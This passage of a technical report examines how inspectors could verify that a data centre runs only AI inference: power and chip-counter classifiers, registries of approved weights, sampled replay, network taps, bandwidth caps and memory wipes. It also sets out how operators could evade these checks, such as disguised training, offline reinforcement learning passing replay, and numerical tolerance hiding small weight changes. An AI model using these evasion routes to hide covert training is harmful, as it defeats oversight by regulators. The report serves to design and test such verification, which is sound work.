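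A meter for a whole building is easier to install but gives a much coarser signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power use of a data centre in which training alternates between computing and communication about once a second. The paper's software tracks this rhythm as its speed drifts. With a meter that took at least two readings per second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre, and bulk evaluations or other batch jobs might produce a similar rhythm.

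| Source | Measurement | Classes | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | seven chip counters | 26 networks in training | 3,430 jobs | 93% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | nine chip counters | training or not | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current into one chip | training, inference, non-AI | 930 recordings | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | current into one chip | declared work or not | 23.4 hours | at least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
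| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated building power | training or inference | 200 simulated recordings per class | at least 96% detected at 1% false alarms |

Total energy use is a weaker check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work could fit within a plausible electricity reading:

hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) · C + ΔE) / r_hidden

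Here C is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each one could plausibly use, ΔE is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and r_hidden is the energy a hidden operation uses. Suppose the operator declares 100 operations that could each use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. If each hidden operation uses 1 unit and the overheads are known exactly, the reading can't rule out 50 hidden operations.

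With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips and a further limit to account for the time available on the machine, the worst case for hidden work was 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions considered, which included re-running the declared work, it fell to 5.9 percent. But all these figures assume that the declared work took place, and an operator who generated rollouts instead of doing the declared serving would need no additional energy.

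### Why rollouts are harder to classify

None of these five studies includes reinforcement learning rollouts as a separate class. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs consist of supervised training, training spread over several chips, adapter training and disguised training. Their 352 inference runs cover language models, image classification and other media. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference, full training, adapter training and a training variant that combines several batches before each optimizer step.

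The physical differences these classifiers use are mostly missing on a rollout worker. Rahman and Tajdari explain that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference, because training also requires calculating gradients. In reinforcement learning, only the trainer calculates gradients, so a perfect classifier would label a rollout worker's activity as inference.

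In one run of Kimpson's experiment, the chip performed all the computations of training but discarded every update, so the model never changed. The monitor still flagged every window. It therefore responds to the computations of training, not to changes in the model. On a rollout worker, however, the model changes without those computations.

The building meter would have a similar problem. The method searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. A synchronous reinforcement learning step that takes 23 minutes repeats every 1,380 seconds, which is more than 400 times slower than the slowest of these. An inspector could look for this slower rhythm by taking one reading per minute, but recording ten cycles would take almost four hours. Asynchronous training could smooth out even this rhythm.

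Different kinds of rollouts may also produce different signals. Hong and colleagues found that most of the work in mathematics rollouts was generating text, while agent rollouts depended mainly on storing and reusing long histories. Memory speed limits text generation, while computing speed limits prompt reading, so the two load the chip differently. A classifier meant to detect reinforcement learning might instead learn to recognize long answers and then flag every service that offers a reasoning model.

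### When the operator has a reason to hide

Accuracy measured on cooperative users is best treated as an upper limit. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43 to 87 percent of training under the hardest disguises when it had not been trained on those disguises, but at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, detection of one unfamiliar disguise ranged from 48 to 88 percent until they added a rule that checked for the optimizer step.

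Disguises also slow training, by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. They would probably slow rollouts less, because there is no gradient calculation to conceal. Gholipour and colleagues also note that the trainer can choose the tasks, their order and how to group them, while a serving company has to answer requests as they arrive. Reloading weights less often might set the operator back the most, though it has done little harm in experiments on small models.

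The source of the data matters as much as the classifier. A cloud customer can't easily alter the provider's records, so results from cooperative users may hold fairly well when a provider checks its customers. If the operator owns the data centre, it controls those records and the software that reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware would prevent forged readings. External sensors don't require that assumption, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with them, such as estimating how much power a given workload should use.

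Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to classify workloads from power and similar measurements when the opponent is a state. They suggest giving the inspector temporary access to the operator's code to record correctly labelled examples on the operator's own chips, which the inspector would have to supervise closely. When Kimpson set the threshold with a type of work that was missing from the main reference, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms. An inspector can find such failures by running a known example of the forbidden work. For an inference-only allocation, that example should include rollouts.

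### The missing experiment

Researchers could separate the effect of the requests from the effect of changing weights by running four groups of workloads on the same chips with the same model.

| | Fixed weights | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| User requests | ordinary serving | live retraining |
| Rollout requests | evaluations, synthetic data, offline reinforcement learning | conventional reinforcement learning |

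The user requests should include chat, reasoning and coding agents. The rollouts should cover mathematics, human-preference training and agents, in both synchronous and asynchronous systems. The researchers would test full reloads, sparse updates and adapters, with weights changing at intervals from one to several hundred optimizer steps. They would also need weight loads unrelated to training, such as restarts and switches between models, and a separate group with the trainer inside the allocation. As a control, the software could reload identical weights on the same schedule. An instrument that responded equally to identical and changed weights would be detecting the transfer rather than the change in weights.

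Synthetic data generation and offline reinforcement learning should be impossible to tell apart, since their requests and weights can be identical. A classifier that appears to separate them has probably learned an accidental difference between the recordings.

The researchers should record scheduling logs, network and storage traffic, chip counters, current-probe readings and the power draw of the group of machines at the same time, with synchronized clocks. A hash after every load would provide the correct labels. They could then report how well each instrument works alone and how much it adds to the others. The test should cover several machines, because almost all of the current-probe evidence comes from a single chip.

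The test set should contain serving programs, training systems, models and chip types that the classifier has never seen. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on new recordings from the same type of chip. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Holding out the software matters especially for rollouts because, according to *ROSE*, the teams responsible for serving and for reinforcement learning often share one inference engine. A classifier that only recognizes the engine could therefore fail in a real company. A second team should also try to hide rollouts from the finished classifier and report how much this slowed training.

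The results should give a detection rate for each kind of rollout and reload interval, since a monitor could miss all of the rarest reloads and still have high overall accuracy. They should also give the number of false alarms per allocation per month, separately for each benign workload. If a test produces no false alarms in T hours, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/T per hour. Showing that a monitor raises at most one false alarm every 30 days would therefore take about 2,160 hours of ordinary serving with no alarms, compared with the 0.475 hours of text generation in Kimpson's test.

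## Would a list of approved weights work better than watching for reloads?

A list of approved weights would probably detect reinforcement learning more reliably than a count of reloads, because the inspector can check outputs directly instead of guessing from patterns. The operator registers each version of a model in advance, and any output from an unregistered version is a breach. Even if the operator reloads only once in a run, the new version would produce thousands of answers, and the inspector needs to catch only one. However, nobody has yet built the complete recording system, and the check can't detect training on answers from an approved model.

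### Registration, recording and replay

The operator first computes a cryptographic hash of each model version and gives it to the inspector. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it prevents the operator from substituting another version later. Registration has to cover every adapter and the exact number format in use, since the same model gives slightly different outputs in BF16 and FP8. Under the proposal in Naci Cankaya's system overview for MIRI, developers would register every version they train but run only those on an approved list, perhaps after each passes a standard set of tests. The rule would also cover models a company runs only for its own staff.

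Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, then record what enters and leaves the allocation. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator stores the traffic and an index that links the hashes to individual requests. If the operator later altered a stored record, it would no longer match its hash.

Later, the inspector draws a random sample of records, so the operator can't predict which ones will be checked. The operator loads them into a sealed facility that releases only results in an agreed format. The facility checks each record against its hash, loads the declared model version and runs the request again, a step known as replay. Because models choose tokens partly at random, the operator also has to record the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. With the same seed and weights, the replay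 should produce the same answer.

A rollout from an updated policy should fail this check if the operator attributes it to an approved version. If the operator declares the true version instead, that version's hash won't be on the list. The result doesn't depend on how often the weights change, how much data the changes take up or what the requests look like.

No amount of sampling would expose offline reinforcement learning, in which all the rollouts come from the original model. If that model is on the list, every replay succeeds. The list would stop the operator from generating a second round of rollouts with the improved model, but in small experiments a single round brought most of the benefit.

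### How many records to replay

If the inspector replays each record with probability q, and k records come from an unregistered version, the chance of replaying at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^k

The training run on multiplication problems has 1,024 rollouts per batch. If the inspector replays one record in a thousand, the chance of catching a single batch is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or 64 percent. After five batches, it is 99.4 percent. The table applies the formula to other training runs, assuming that a replay always reveals the wrong version.

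| Rollouts from unregistered versions | Number | Replay share 0.1% | Replay share 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of multiplication problems | 1,024 | 64% | 10% |
| OAPL coding run after its only reload | at least 4,000 | 98% | 33% |
| One training step of Kimi K2 | 6,400 | 99.8% | 47% |
| 100 batches of multiplication problems | 102,400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The OAPL run needed just one new version of the model, so a test that counts reloads would almost certainly miss it. Random replay would very likely catch it, because the new version had to answer at least 4,000 problems to be useful for training.

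An inspector can also calculate the chance of detection from the share of records that are false. If that share is p and the inspector replays n records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 replays would detect misreporting of 0.1 percent of records with a probability of 96 percent. The chance doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic, so a larger allocation doesn't need a larger sample to detect the same false share with the same confidence.

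Replaying requests takes a modest amount of computing power. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight and token, replaying them takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which three current server processors could do in a day at 60 percent of their peak speed. Imitating the exact rounding of an AI chip would take at least ten times as long, so an inspector would need about 30 processors to finish in a day, but no AI chips.

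### Recording traffic between parties that distrust each other

If the inspector and the operator belong to rival states, the inspector might fear that the operator built the network tap to omit records, and the operator might fear that the tap sends secrets to the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that doesn't require either side to trust the other's electronics. The inspector supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything that processor sends out, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building.

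The device also replaces packet header values that a replay could not reproduce. It needs random numbers that neither the operator nor the inspector controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the operator commits to 1011 and the inspector to 0110, the result is 1101. Either side can make the result unpredictable by choosing its own number at random.

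Taps at the edge of a data centre are cheap because relatively little data crosses that boundary. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts their upfront cost below 0.01 percent of the monitored data centre's cost. The target in the system overview is a total verification cost under 10 percent, ideally under 1 percent, with installation in weeks or months. Taps on the much faster links inside a data centre would be harder to install and would probably have to sample the traffic.

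Edge taps work well when the cluster only generates rollouts, because every rollout has to cross the boundary to reach the trainer. If the whole training cycle runs inside the cluster, the rollouts stay there and the inspector never sees them. But the trained model is of little use until the operator moves it out or lets it answer requests, and either would put traffic on the record that no approved version could reproduce. The inspector would therefore probably discover the training late, when the operator tried to use the model.

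The device doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They cite other teams' equipment that does similar work at full speed, and expect a small demonstration to cost several months' salary for a few engineers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps and replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

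### Numerical noise

A replay can fail even when the operator is honest, because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, since each small number is rounded away when added separately, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how many requests they process together. The same model can therefore calculate slightly different token probabilities for the same prompt and occasionally choose a different token.

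One solution is to accept small differences and judge the results statistically, as in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). But any tolerance leaves part of the output unverified. Using an earlier test on a 30-billion-weight model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate the unverified part at about 0.1 bits per token, out of a theoretical maximum of about 17. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full output, this would total 40 megabits per second. They consider this unverified output by far the largest remaining gap in their design.

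Tolerance is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, because consecutive versions of the model are so similar. A version one optimizer step away from an approved one might give answers within the permitted error. If a replay recognizes a breach with probability s, the detection formula becomes

1 − (1 − qs)^k

Let s be the chance that replaying an answer from unapproved weights reveals a mismatch with the approved model. If each of 4,000 rollouts has a 0.1 percent chance of being replayed, the chance of detection falls from 98 percent when s is 100 percent to 33 percent when s is 10 percent. Researchers could measure s directly by replaying answers from versions one, ten and a hundred optimizer steps away from the approved model.

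Exact replay would avoid the problem. Cankaya found that standard serving software usually produces bit-for-bit identical results if five things stay the same: the type of chip, the weights in their deployed format, the division of the model across chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, so the operator has to record one extra whole number per generation step. If the software mixes prompt reading and text generation in one step, the operator also has to log which phase each request was in and how long the request was.

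The exceptions were some models with weights stored as small integers. Their software added partial results in whatever order they finished, so two identical runs could give different results. Switching one such model to another routine in the same serving program made its results repeatable.

The inspector doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In a test on the attention part of a small model, with a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched those of the real chip. The program doesn't yet handle chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, the design that most frontier developers use. The mixture-of-experts models tested on real chips did give repeatable results, except for one with integer weights.

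Exact replay also allows a stricter comparison, in which the operator records a hash of the model's internal values at the last layer and last token of a long text. Those values depend on nearly all the preceding calculations, so changing 1 percent of the weights should almost always change the hash, even if the visible answer stays the same.

Some mismatches will still come from faulty memory or software errors. If a fault spoils one honest record in a million and the inspector replays 3,200 records a day from each allocation, one allocation would cause a false mismatch about every ten months, and a thousand would cause about three a day. The system overview therefore calls for tests that identify typical errors before an agreement begins, and for an agreed series of increasingly detailed checks after a mismatch. A single failure among thousands of successful replays would suggest a fault,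 while many failures within the same hour would be much harder to explain innocently.

### Limits on each computation

Replay shows that the declared program ran, but the inspector still has to know that the program was doing inference. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to read the program. A workload is "compartmentalized" if its traffic can be divided into pairs of inputs x and outputs y such that, for every pair,

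size(x) ≤ a, size(y) ≤ b, work(x → y) ≤ c

where a, b and c are agreed limits and every computation starts from the same frozen copy of the weights and code.

Inference easily stays within the limits. A request of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, and the answer depends only on that request and the frozen model. A model trained on a trillion tokens depends on about a million times as much input. The operator couldn't stay within the limits by declaring each training step as a separate computation, because each step also needs the training state produced by the previous ones. For a model as large as Kimi K3, that state takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the million-token request.

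For rollouts, the margin is smaller. An answer from an updated policy depends on the prompt and on all the weight changes since the frozen copy was made. One sparse update to a model with a trillion weights is about 20 gigabytes, 10,000 times the size of the million-token request. For a model with 7 billion weights, an update is 140 megabytes, only 70 times the size of the request. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their test while running frontier training, even with algorithms designed for the purpose. Their conclusion concerns frontier training, and extending it to small models would require further tests.

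### Plan A's combination of measures

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed combining replay with several cruder restrictions. Its scenario, Plan A, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040, and the project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Inspectors would remove the fast network between racks of chips, limit traffic on the remaining connections, periodically erase the machines' memory and replay a sample of outputs. Cryptographic proofs might later replace some of the replay.

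One published assessment of these proposals argued that a successful replay would show only that the operator had declared the program correctly, since a training program can also produce reproducible outputs. A contributor to Plan A replied that inspectors would accept only approved inference code running approved weights. Inspectors would then check whether both the code and the weights are on the list, without having to decide whether an unfamiliar program is training.

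The cruder measures are useful because they still work if replay is imperfect. They limit how much unregistered data can reach a machine and how long it can stay there.

### Bandwidth caps and sparse updates

Removing the fast network would not be enough. By rough estimates, it can carry about 4 terabytes per second for each rack, and the ordinary network, which carries prompts and answers, can carry about 1 terabyte per second, so the ordinary network needs a cap too. The assessment suggests 10 megabytes per second, assuming that a rack serving text needs a few megabytes per second.

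At that speed, a trainer that sends only the changed values can deliver a sparse BF16 update of 20 gigabytes in 33 minutes, or 43 updates a day. That is close to the 46 daily reloads in AReaL's run with a 32-billion-weight model. Sending a complete model with a trillion weights in FP8 would take about 28 hours, which seems far too slow for reinforcement learning.

| Cap per rack | Full model, 1 trillion weights, FP8 | Sparse update, 1 trillion weights, BF16 | Sparse update, 7 billion weights, BF16 |
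|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 33 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 5.6 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 2.3 days | 23 minutes |

A cap therefore has to be low enough to restrict sparse updates, and even then it restricts large models much more than small ones. A strict cap would also affect legitimate services. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates from Google's traffic in late 2025 that a rack with the capacity of about 100 H100 chips receives 20 kilobytes of text per second, so a cap of 100 kilobytes per second would leave enough room for text. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second when their small cluster generated images, and agents that watch a computer screen may need to receive video continuously.

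Separate limits on incoming and outgoing data would help, because new weights come in while images and videos generated for users go out. For a text service, the inspector could set the incoming limit close to what prompts require. Approved weights could enter through another connection that checks their hash, so loading a model would not count towards that limit.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that uses traffic limits without replay. The design divides a data centre into small groups of chips, limits each group's traffic based on its number of chips, and sends every user request to a randomly chosen group. The inspector doesn't need to analyse the traffic, but can't tell whether the permitted data is prompts or sparse updates.

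### Memory wipes

A memory wipe removes everything on a machine, including unregistered weights, and the operator then reloads only approved material. Proving that the machine erased its memory is difficult. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the inspector sends a short starting value and the machine uses it to fill its memory with pseudo-random numbers, each calculated from earlier ones. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. In Amodo's set-up, a processor could perform about 40,900 calculations within the assumed limit of one millisecond, but replacing a missing number would take at least 65,536. A machine can therefore answer reliably only if it has stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

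Amodo tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and on part of a server with H200 chips. The disks were the slowest part. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second slowed down sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about 95 minutes to fill. From this, Amodo estimated that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space would take more than 24 hours. Without the disks, the estimate for one GB200 tray is 43 minutes. Neither estimate comes from wiping an actual GB200.

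Some memory may also remain unwiped. The assessment of Plan A calculated from Amodo's figures that this could exceed 100 terabytes per rack, mainly spare capacity inside the disks that the main computer can't normally address. Amodo expects less than one gibibyte of unwiped memory once it has built a smaller operating system. The two numbers probably measure different things, since a smaller operating system would free ordinary memory but would not make the disks' spare capacity addressable.

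The Plan A contributor replied that racks used for inference don't need disks. The operator could keep the disks outside the racks, in a bank of approved weights, and quickly reload each rack after a wipe. That would remove the hidden disk capacity and bring the time down to Amodo's 43 minutes. The contributor also suggested having servers controlled by the inspector fill a rack with random data through its fastest links. At 4 terabytes per second, sending the 500 terabytes that Amodo gives for a whole rack would take about two minutes, but nobody has tested this.

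A 43-minute wipe would take up 3 percent of a machine's time if done daily and 12 percent if done every six hours. If machines were wiped every six hours and incoming data were capped at 1 megabyte per second, at most 22 gigabytes could arrive between wipes, which is about the size of one sparse update for a trillion-weight model. Either measure alone would allow far more data. Small models would again be harder to restrict, since 22 gigabytes is more than enough to hold a complete model with 7 billion weights.

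### How strict each measure has to be

The same forum post gives thresholds for slowing training substantially with current algorithms. In its author's view, any one of these would be enough:

- checks that account for more than 95 percent of a machine's computing or memory
- memory wipes every few minutes
- replay that leaves less than 0.01 percent of the output unverified

Published work falls short of all three. Amodo's estimate of 43 minutes is longer than the interval between wipes that the post requires. The noise estimate of 0.1 bits out of 17 is about 0.6 percent, roughly 60 times the threshold for replay. Exact replay could meet that threshold if operators record all the necessary details and avoid software with unpredictable rounding.

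Checks on total computing or memory would replay a sample of requests, measure what they used and compare the total with the machine's capacity. At first, the author was unsure whether governments could introduce any of these measures at short notice. In a later edit, the author is more optimistic, especially about replay and memory checks, and predicts prototypes of some measures within months. Memory wipes received the least favourable rating, because more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory would have to be erased.

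These thresholds are one person's judgement after about a week of work. The author guesses that it would take at least a year to develop algorithms that get around such measures, if it is possible at all, unless AI greatly speeds up the research. Each threshold is also for a measure used alone. The calculation for wipes and caps suggests that two measures below their thresholds might be enough together, at least for large models.

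### Keeping secrets during replay

Replay requires a machine with access to the model, the prompts and the answers. If the inspector supplies the machine, the operator has to worry about leaks. Limiting its connection to 1 kilobit per second would protect the weights, since sending a trillion FP8 weights would take about 250 years. But a private conversation or a description of a new algorithm could still leak, because ten kilobytes of text would take only 80 seconds to send. If the operator supplies the machine, the secrets are safer, but the inspector has less reason to believe the result.

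MIRI's overview describes a design in which large computers perform the replay behind an air gap, while small, simple devices from both parties check the hashes and control what leaves. Several devices from different suppliers repeat the critical calculations, so an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way. The design reduces the risk of leaks but adds many components that both sides have to inspect and guard.

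A more elegant solution would be zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove that a registered model produced an answer without revealing the weights. In one test on very small models, generating the proof took over a million times as long as running the model. Proving only a random sample of tokens would be more practical. If the operator set aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs, it could prove about one token in a billion. That estimate is disputed for long texts, because a proof may also have to cover every earlier token, which could multiply the computing needed by another 10,000.

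For customers who trust the chip manufacturer, cloud providers could more simply have a trusted execution environment attest which model produced an output. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer this through their model interfaces, and that OpenAI and Anthropic don't document it. It describes requiring attestation by law as feasible within two to three years, because the hardware already exists. Rival governments probably wouldn't rely on it alone, since each would suspect the other of influencing the manufacturers.

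Operators may also try to keep forbidden work out of the records, so independent testers need to try to defeat all of these systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an arrangement in which a government-funded research institute provides a working cluster and an independent team that tries to break claims such as "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". The institute sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the results are published even if the verification fails.

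### Undeclared hardware

A list of approved weights can restrict only the hardware that inspectors know about. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing before an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval and assumes competent work on both sides. The median corresponds to about 1.5 million H100 chips. At the efficiency assumed in the MIRI treaty, that many chips would reach the limit of 10^24 operations for new training runs in about 11 minutes.

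Hidden chips reduce the value of very strict controls on declared hardware. If 0.1 percent of the world's computing is hidden, slowing training on the other 99.9 percent by more than a factor of 1,000 would bring little further benefit, because most of the remaining training would take place on the hidden chips. But the list would still stop a hidden trainer from using declared machines to generate rollouts from updated models. Rollouts take up most of the time in training for long reasoning, so the trainer would have to use much of its hidden computing on them.

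### Services that update often

Registration can work with frequent updates as long as approval is fast. Cursor's Tab model, which learns from users, may change up to 16 times a day. Hashing a one-terabyte model takes about a minute at the speed Miahi and Belilovsky measured, so it would not delay approval much. But a full set of safety tests for each version could take much longer than the 1.5 hours between releases at that rate.

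If the agreement treated such a product as licensed training, the operator could register each new version automatically and submit only a sample of versions for tests. Replay would confirm that users received answers from the registered versions, and the inspector could see from the register exactly how often the model changed. Without such a licence, automatic registration would defeat the purpose of the list, because an operator could register every step of an ordinary training run and never produce an output from an unregistered version.

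The operator also has to keep old versions for as long as the inspector may ask for a replay. At 16 versions a day for 90 days, that is 1,440 versions. Full copies of a one-terabyte model would take up 1.4 petabytes. If each version differed from the last by only 20 gigabytes, one full copy and the differences would take up about 30 terabytes.
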